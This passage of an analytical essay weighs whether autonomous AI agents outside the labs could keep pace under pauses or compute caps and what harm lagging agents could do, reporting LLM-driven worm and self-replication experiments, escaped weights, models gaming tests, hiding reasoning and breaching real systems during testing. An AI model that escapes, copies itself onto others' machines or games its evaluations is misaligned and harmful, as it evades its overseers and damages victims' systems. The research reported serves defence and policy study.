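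Ngo's standard was massively throttling the agents, while Greenblatt's was fully cutting them off. A pause can still work if a few agents keep running on poor hardware, as long as they don't overtake the labs before it ends. Throttling is enough for agents that have to train their own models, because a steady loss of chips keeps them from ever catching up. It isn't enough for an agent that already has frontier weights, because that agent is level with the labs when the pause begins.

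The rest of the disagreement is empirical, and nobody has much evidence. Ngo's reply assumes that the political will to stop the labs would extend to hunting down agents. Another commenter in 2024 was only about 60% confident that humanity would respond that cautiously. He knew of no law anywhere against an autonomous AI that otherwise obeyed the law. Stopping such agents would also take the cooperation of dozens of countries, and if the agents behaved like small businesses, the public might not care. The incidents of 2026 have made people more alarmed, but the labs could still switch off the agents involved.

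It is also unclear whether known companies are much easier to police. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs log every use of their chips and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They think their basic method would be too weak against a company determined to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. At the end of 2025, 6% of OpenAI's compute was about 105,000 H100-equivalents, 23 times what the $100 million group can rent. Even with a well-run audit, a lab could therefore hide more research within the margin of error than the group could do with all its chips. This weakens Greenblatt's contrast between companies and agents, though it doesn't make the agents any easier to find.

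The LessWrong post that restated Ngo's case in August 2026 raised a further worry. Agents that never reach the frontier might still prevent a pause, because the labs would feel they had to stay ahead of them. An example from Carlsmith gives a sense of how strong that reason would be. He supposes that a country rushing to build superintelligence runs a 50% risk of human extinction, and that the risk is 10% if it and its rival both hold back. Now add a chance *p* that an outside agent builds it first while they wait, and assume the worst, that this means certain extinction. The risk of holding back becomes

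10% × (1 − *p*) + *p*

which stays below 50% as long as *p* is under 44%. Carlsmith made up his percentages to illustrate the logic, and this counts nothing except extinction. But outside agents would have to be quite likely to win before they gave anyone a good reason to rush.

The restatement favored slowing down over pausing, partly because a pause could create an overhang, in which chips and ideas accumulate and the labs use them all at once afterwards. A commenter objected that stopping one part of AI development also slows the others, so fewer chips would accumulate. An overhang would be bad for outside agents. If a lab's chips kept tripling every year through a two-year pause, the lab would end the pause with about 3,300 times as many as the $100 million group. Even if the agents had gained on the lab's models by then, the lab could soon train much better ones.

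### Four kinds of slowdown

"Slowing down" can mean several policies, and they affect outside agents in different ways.

| Policy | The frontier | Defenders' tools | Outside agents' compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower training | Advances more slowly | Improve more slowly | Little direct change |
| Full pause | Stands still | Stay as good as today's, with more chips to run them | Falls only if governments also pursue the agents |
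| No public deployment | Advances inside the labs | Stall for nearly everyone else | May grow, because the agents face weaker competitors |
| Cap on compute | Advances mainly through software | Improve more slowly | Falls if the cap comes with checks on all chips |

**Slower training** at the labs would help outside agents gain ground through their own research only if the slowdown were very large. If its compute stays flat, an agent with λ = ¼ keeps pace only if the labs advance 9 times more slowly than in the illustrative case. With λ = ½, the labs would have to advance 38 times more slowly. One proposal on LessWrong would spread the amount of progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. At ten years, an agent with λ = ¼ would just about keep up.

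The labs' commitments are far smaller. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its smaller research runs continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found this offer badly inadequate and compared it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of capability. Over six generations, the 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

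Neither measure would much help an agent that is 2.7 years behind. A delay could matter more for agents that download open models. If those models are five months behind, a six-week delay at every leading lab would cut the labs' lead by more than a quarter.

Amodei rejects a full pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. He calls it infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because the technology has great benefits. A pause would also affect outside agents in a way the 2024 exchange didn't discuss, because the labs would stop producing stronger models that could escape or leak. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet with a lasting botnet. If training stopped, that swarm might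 never exist, though the agents already outside the labs would have longer to improve.

A pause would also free the chips that the labs use for training. If the labs used those chips to serve customers, defenders could run many more copies of the best existing models. Outside agents would then face more competition for paid work, although the extra supply might also lower what they pay to rent chips.

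**Withholding deployment** was the main worry in the August restatement. It argued that if governments forced the labs not to release frontier models, outside agents would no longer be competing against frontier AI and could take over the economy. This is partly right. If the labs' public models stopped improving while open developers kept going, an agent running on a downloaded model could match most defenders' tools in about five months, even as it fell further behind the models inside the labs. But taking over the economy would require much more than equal software, because those defenders would still have far more chips and the labs could use their unreleased models to protect other people's systems.

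The labs already hold some models back. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that it used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data but had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quoted the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first let only trusted testers use its strongest hacking abilities. Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. If the testers include the people who secure widely used software, this approach avoids much of the harm that the restatement predicts.

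By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarised an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Employees worried that reinforcement learning teaches advanced models to game their tests, and that the models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'* described another option of offering the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

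Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The possibility of escape supports this, because an agent that left a lab with unreleased weights would have a better model than any defender outside the labs. At present, that lead might last a few months. For example, 114 days may have passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable. If the labs stopped releasing models, the lead would last until open developers caught up.

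**A cap on compute** leaves the labs free to improve their software. In the illustrative case, freezing a lab's chips removes half of its yearly progress. If progress were twice as fast and chips still only tripled, the freeze would remove a quarter. The true effect would be somewhat larger, because a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. thezvi quoted a METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, who doubted that limiting compute was a good idea, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently.

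The effect of a cap depends heavily on its details. A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. It also wouldn't restrict the $100 million group, which can't do that many operations in a year. A limit on the share of compute that goes to research would still let research compute grow with the lab's total. In Dean and Larsen's example, a lab cuts capabilities research from 66% of its compute to 20% and raises the share that serves customers from about a fifth to 51%. That would more than double the compute available to run models for customers, including defenders. But if the lab's total compute quadruples every year, within about ten months it would be using as much compute for capabilities research as it did before the cut.

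The way a cap is enforced would matter more to outside agents than the cap itself. Frontier AI depends on a very specific supply chain for chips, which Carlsmith considers an important source of leverage. If a government kept a register of chips and made cloud companies check their customers, it could use these measures to find both unlicensed labs and outside agents. The LessWrong proposal for a slowdown also calls for hardware that can detect whether a chip is training a model or only running one. That would make it harder for an agent to train on newly built chips, but the millions of chips already in use presumably lack this feature.

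### Proposals at the end of 2026

So far the labs have made only voluntary commitments. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and has objected to anything that might hold it back. AP expects Democrats to have a new chance to pass binding rules when they take over Congress in 2027, but expects it to be difficult.

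Amodei now wants Congress to legislate. His outline includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a significantly more powerful model to improve its successors. A law could control the pace of frontier development by either limiting the compute used to make AI more capable or forbidding training and deployment beyond set levels of ability without adequate safeguards. UA.News reported that he prefers the second approach. That approach would suit defenders better than a ban on deployment, because labs could release a model once they had made it safe enough.

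OpenAI has proposed that each lab adopt limits for itself, based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross a limit until it can monitor its models well enough. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reported that OpenAI expects new abilities to appear at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. A limit just above that range would halt pretraining at a fixed level, which outside agents could slowly approach. The frontier could still advance, since reinforcement learning can make a model much better without changing its pretraining loss.

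Three bills in Congress would go further by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department and letting the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. A regulator that often refused approval would in effect be withholding deployment, unless it also allowed limited access for defenders. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

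The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is the only one of these proposals that deals directly with the pace of development. It would let a federal AI agency limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or limit what goes into developing them. The agency could use those powers to slow training or cap compute. The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give a lab a financial reason to keep its models from leaving the lab.

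Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. A permanent ban would give outside agents unlimited time to catch up, so enforcement against them would also have to be permanent.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the illustrative case, a lab's effective compute grows 27-fold over those 18 months. An outside group with flat compute would fall another nine months behind before the limits applied, even if it learned everything the lab learned about software.

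## What an agent that stays behind can still do

Even if outside agents fall years behind the labs, they may still be able to do serious harm. People often treat whether these agents will keep up and whether they can do harm as the same question. Ngo claimed only that such agents would fall behind and that other dangers were larger.

### Relative and absolute capability

Many of the things an outside agent might try are contests, so success depends on its relative capability, meaning how good it is compared with its opponents. To win customers, it has to be better or cheaper than other sellers. To rob a well-defended bank, it has to outwit defenders who may be using newer models.

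Other jobs have a fixed difficulty. A router that still has its factory password is as easy to get into as it was ten years ago, however good the labs' models have become. Success at these jobs depends on the agent's absolute capability, meaning what it can do regardless of what anyone else can.

GPT-3 could have made its only owner rich in 2011. Better models would outcompete it today, but it would still write a passable email just as well. Someone who only wanted to defraud people by sending a million such emails would find it nearly as useful as ever, although spam filters have improved.

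Better models can also make older ones more expensive to run. In *Import AI 467*, Clark cites the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that if a single H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the going rate. An outside agent with an older model would have to pay the same rent, so it could run out of money even if it worked as well as before. An agent on stolen machines wouldn't have this problem.

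Some very costly cyberattacks have needed no AI. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) gives two examples of worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. In 2017, WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused over $10 billion of damage. Both exploited a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

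### A worm on a test network

WannaCry carried a fixed set of attacks, so people could stop it by patching the vulnerabilities it used. Guan and colleagues built a worm driven by a language model to test whether it could work out a different attack for each machine. They left out features that would have helped it hide and withheld many details from the published paper.

The test network had 33 virtual machines, standing in for a company's servers, office computers and smart devices. Each had at least one known type of weakness, and the planted flaws included the one WannaCry had used nine years earlier. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers didn't retrain the model, but gave it tools, a memory and reference material. They started the worm on one machine, left it alone for seven days, and repeated the experiment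 15 times.

On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and started new copies on 20.4 (61.8%). Guan and colleagues give the share it took control of as 73.8%, which matches 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses.

Only 44% of individual attempts to take control succeeded. But the worm's copies kept returning to machines that had resisted earlier attempts, and each new attempt could take a different approach. An unreliable model can do well this way if failures have no consequences. On a monitored network, each failure would also give defenders a chance to notice the worm.

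The results also suggest that a model's abilities don't depend only on its weights. Guan and colleagues think that models this small, which earlier studies had dismissed as too weak for such attacks, mainly lacked information that the surrounding software can supply. They tested this on three machines whose flaws had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. Given public information about the flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. An outside agent running an old model can therefore still learn about new weaknesses.

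The experiment is weaker evidence that such a worm could support itself on stolen hardware. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with GPUs, and copies on the others had to use a model running on another machine. In the main runs, a pool of GPUs supplied by the researchers did all the inference. In a separate test, the worm tried to install the model on a real GPU and start a working copy there, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues say the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would have from a single GPU.

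### Copying a whole model

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Palisade Research experiments in which the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. The agent and its target each ran in a separate container (a sealed-off software environment) on a GPU server. The target ran a web application that the researchers had written with one easily exploited flaw. They told the agent to break in and set up a copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it work as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

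The table shows the results for the first target, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. The Claude and GPT models installed the largest Qwen model instead of themselves.

| Model | Runs | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
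| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 | 33% |

Refusals greatly reduce some models' success rates. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of its 124 runs and produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. But anyone can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing, so its refusals offer little protection.

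Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the target in every run that they didn't refuse, but usually failed to get the copied model working. So most of Claude's improvement came in moving large files and installing software. Labs train their models to do this kind of ordinary technical work for paying customers, and open models are getting better at it too. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single GPU, did as well as GPT-5.4 and far better than the Claude model of a year earlier. Small models lag by about a year on general benchmarks, but lagged by much less on this narrow task.

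The copies could also make further copies. In one demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then to Finland and then to India, with each copy breaking into the next machine. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers ended the experiment.

At this speed, the number of suitable targets soon limits the agent. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder. An agent that made one attempt an hour and succeeded a third of the time would produce 80 copies in those 10 days, but it would need 240 targets as weak as the ones in the experiment, all with a suitable GPU. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

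Cheap devices are easier to find. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, describe Anthropic's experiments in which a small model with 9 billion weights set up inference on eight of nine types of hardware, from small Nvidia Jetson boards to data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that GLM-5.2 spread a model to all eight simulated devices in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 was running on a separate server, and the model it installed was far smaller. On real TV boxes, the 9-billion-weight model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a new host.

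Anthropic also estimated that a botnet of these boxes the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, would provide about as much inference as 40 H100s. That is roughly 1/44,000 of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025.

A botnet can still do damage with little compute. In October 2016, part of the Mirai botnet flooded a company that directs internet users to websites with traffic, and many Americans couldn't reach Twitter or Netflix for hours. The attack needed only a large number of internet-connected devices.

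### What the experiments left out

Black and colleagues divided autonomous replication into obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a lab, copying them onto new machines, and staying on those machines for a long time. The worm and Palisade experiments mainly tested copying. Both used open-weight models, so the agents didn't have to get weights out of a lab.

| Condition | Guan and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
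|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Searched a network where every machine had a weakness | Researchers named the target |
| Real defences | No antivirus, active firewall or monitoring | No defensive layers |
| Earning an income | Not tested | Not tested |
| Long-term survival | Seven days, with nobody trying to remove it | Under three hours in the longest demonstration |
| Self-improvement | Same model weights throughout | Same model weights throughout |

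The lack of defences is the most serious omission. TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* quotes Trevor Horwitz, head of security at TrustNet, who says real company networks have inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools. He expects this to make it harder for a worm to spread. The security tools would, but old systems and inconsistent settings also let weaknesses survive for years, which would help the worm.

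Earning an income matters less, because an agent that steals all its computing power has no rent to pay. It also doesn't have to improve itself if its targets stay weak, and any operator it has can replace its model with a newer download. Long-term survival matters much more, because security teams would study a worm that had spread widely, learn to recognise it and start removing it. Neither experiment tested how an agent would cope with that.

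### Specialists and defenders

In August 2026, people on LessWrong argued about how much these limits mattered. One user had warned about Guan and colleagues' worm, and another had responded by restating Ngo's case. The first user replied that the restatement wrongly treated everything as a race for general ability, when a worm only has to be good at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding removal. Similarly, a biological virus can be deadly without any general ability. The worm also gets its resources free, while the people it attacks have to pay for their defences.

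The restatement's author replied that the skill needed to break in depends on the target. If one frontier model attacked a system repeatedly and another repaired every weakness the first one found, a worm with a weaker model would find no way in. Once defenders had done this for most systems, worms would be left with small amounts of computing power that nobody cared about.

This is a good answer for any system that gets such treatment, so the dispute is largely about how many systems will get it and how soon. One commenter asked whether it was happening at all, and thought the Hugging Face incident suggested the opposite. Anthropic's own incidents show how simple the mistakes can be, even at a company with some of the world's best models. OpenAI's models had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during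 testing* (2026), but Anthropic's needed only the configuration error.

The computer security worker who doubted that most companies could keep out a moderately skilled attacker also said that simple scripts could already find the most serious problems in a company's network, but that IT departments rarely ran them. He worried less about unknown flaws that Mythos might find than about computers still running Windows XP, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2014. He considered the weaknesses in the test network easy to exploit, and said that a real network with all of them would be very insecure, but that such weaknesses were not unheard of in working companies.

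A worm pays nothing for stolen computing power, but the machines it can take over most easily have little of it, so the argument about free resources is only partly right. Defenders can also share some costs, because a software company can write one patch and give it to millions of customers. Each customer still has to install the patch, often after checking that it won't break anything, and many fall behind on this.

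### How quickly organisations fix known weaknesses

For its 2026 annual report on data breaches, the American telecoms company Verizon looked at how 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws that the US cybersecurity agency lists as known to be used by attackers. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

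Security Point Break (2026) reports that organisations proactively fixed 63.7 million instances of these flaws in 2025, about 30% more than the year before. But the number of instances rose by 78%, from 296 million to 527 million. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, repeats the Verizon report's comparison to a treadmill that keeps speeding up. His company, Qualys, has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for finding and fixing such flaws, but it also supplied more than a billion records for the analysis.

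These figures mostly describe the time before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers, so they aren't evidence that AI-assisted defence has failed, though they show where it would have to help. Engadget's *Researchers show how AI-powered worms could wreak havoc on the internet* reports that Mythos had uncovered more than 10,000 flaws, and that Anthropic's partners were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, found 2,000, of which 400 were serious or critical.

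Finding more flaws doesn't help an organisation that already has more than it can fix. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* compares the problem to an economy with rising prices and stagnant output, because reports of flaws are multiplying while the capacity to deal with them isn't growing. Some programmes that accept these reports have closed because of the backlog. Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Since Guan and colleagues' worm could use newly published flaws, better bug-finding could make slow organisations less safe until they install the patches.

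AI could eventually install updates too. Clark imagines defensive agents patrolling the internet like white blood cells, and one of the LessWrong commenters asked whether anyone was building an AI administrator that could repair a company's systems without taking them offline. If such a tool became cheap and reliable, the figures for known flaws could improve quickly. Companies would still have to trust it with their most important systems, and it couldn't repair a TV box whose manufacturer had stopped issuing updates.

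For now, defences are likely to improve unevenly. Cloud companies will probably improve theirs first, because they have security staff, access to the best models and expensive chips to protect. That would make it even harder for outside agents to get the compute they need to catch up with the labs. Hospitals, small firms and owners of cheap devices will probably improve theirs last. An agent that broke into a hospital's booking system would gain almost nothing useful for training a model, but it could still harm patients by shutting the system down.

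### Which harms need a lot of compute

If the compute argument is right, an outside agent running on an open-weight model is unlikely to overtake the labs. A worm can spread to thousands of office computers without any copy becoming more capable, and the hardware it collects is poorly suited to research and training. Such agents would also be unlikely to take over large parts of the economy, because they would have to compete with companies using better models.

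An agent needs far less compute to keep committing crimes and causing disruption than to keep up with the labs. With an old model, it could steal data, demand ransoms or knock websites offline for as long as enough weak targets remained. Fixing one flaw wouldn't stop it, because it could change its methods. Shutting down one machine wouldn't stop every copy either, because each copy with a suitable GPU could run its own model. All this could easily happen even if outside agents hold at most 1% of inference compute, as forecast.

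It is uncertain how bad this would get. One LessWrong commenter gave a 20% chance that AI-driven worms would appear by the end of 2026 and an 80% chance that they would be in the wild by the end of 2027. He expected a serious nuisance, perhaps not much worse than ordinary ransomware. The security worker wasn't sure that such agents would cause an explosion in cybercrime, because extortion and handling stolen data take time and money. Another commenter feared that criminals would hide GPUs and sell computing time to outside agents for cryptocurrency, and that police would then have to find every gang to shut the agents down.

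The restatement suggests that some outside agents might make the world safer by alarming people into preparing for more dangerous systems. WannaCry alarmed people too, but nine years later organisations still leave most known, actively exploited flaws at least partly unfixed. People might get used to a steady level of AI-driven crime, as they have to spam and ransomware.

If the difficulty of causing a harm stays fixed, an outside agent's lag only delays the harm. If an attack needs the hacking ability of today's best models, agents running open-weight models could carry it out in six or seven months if the recent lag holds. Defenders can use that time to find and fix the weaknesses. It is more than enough for an organisation that fixes a flaw in the median 43 days, but it doesn't help one that never fixes it. The same delay applies to attacks much worse than ransomware, and the compute argument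 gives no reason to expect a limit on the damage they could do.
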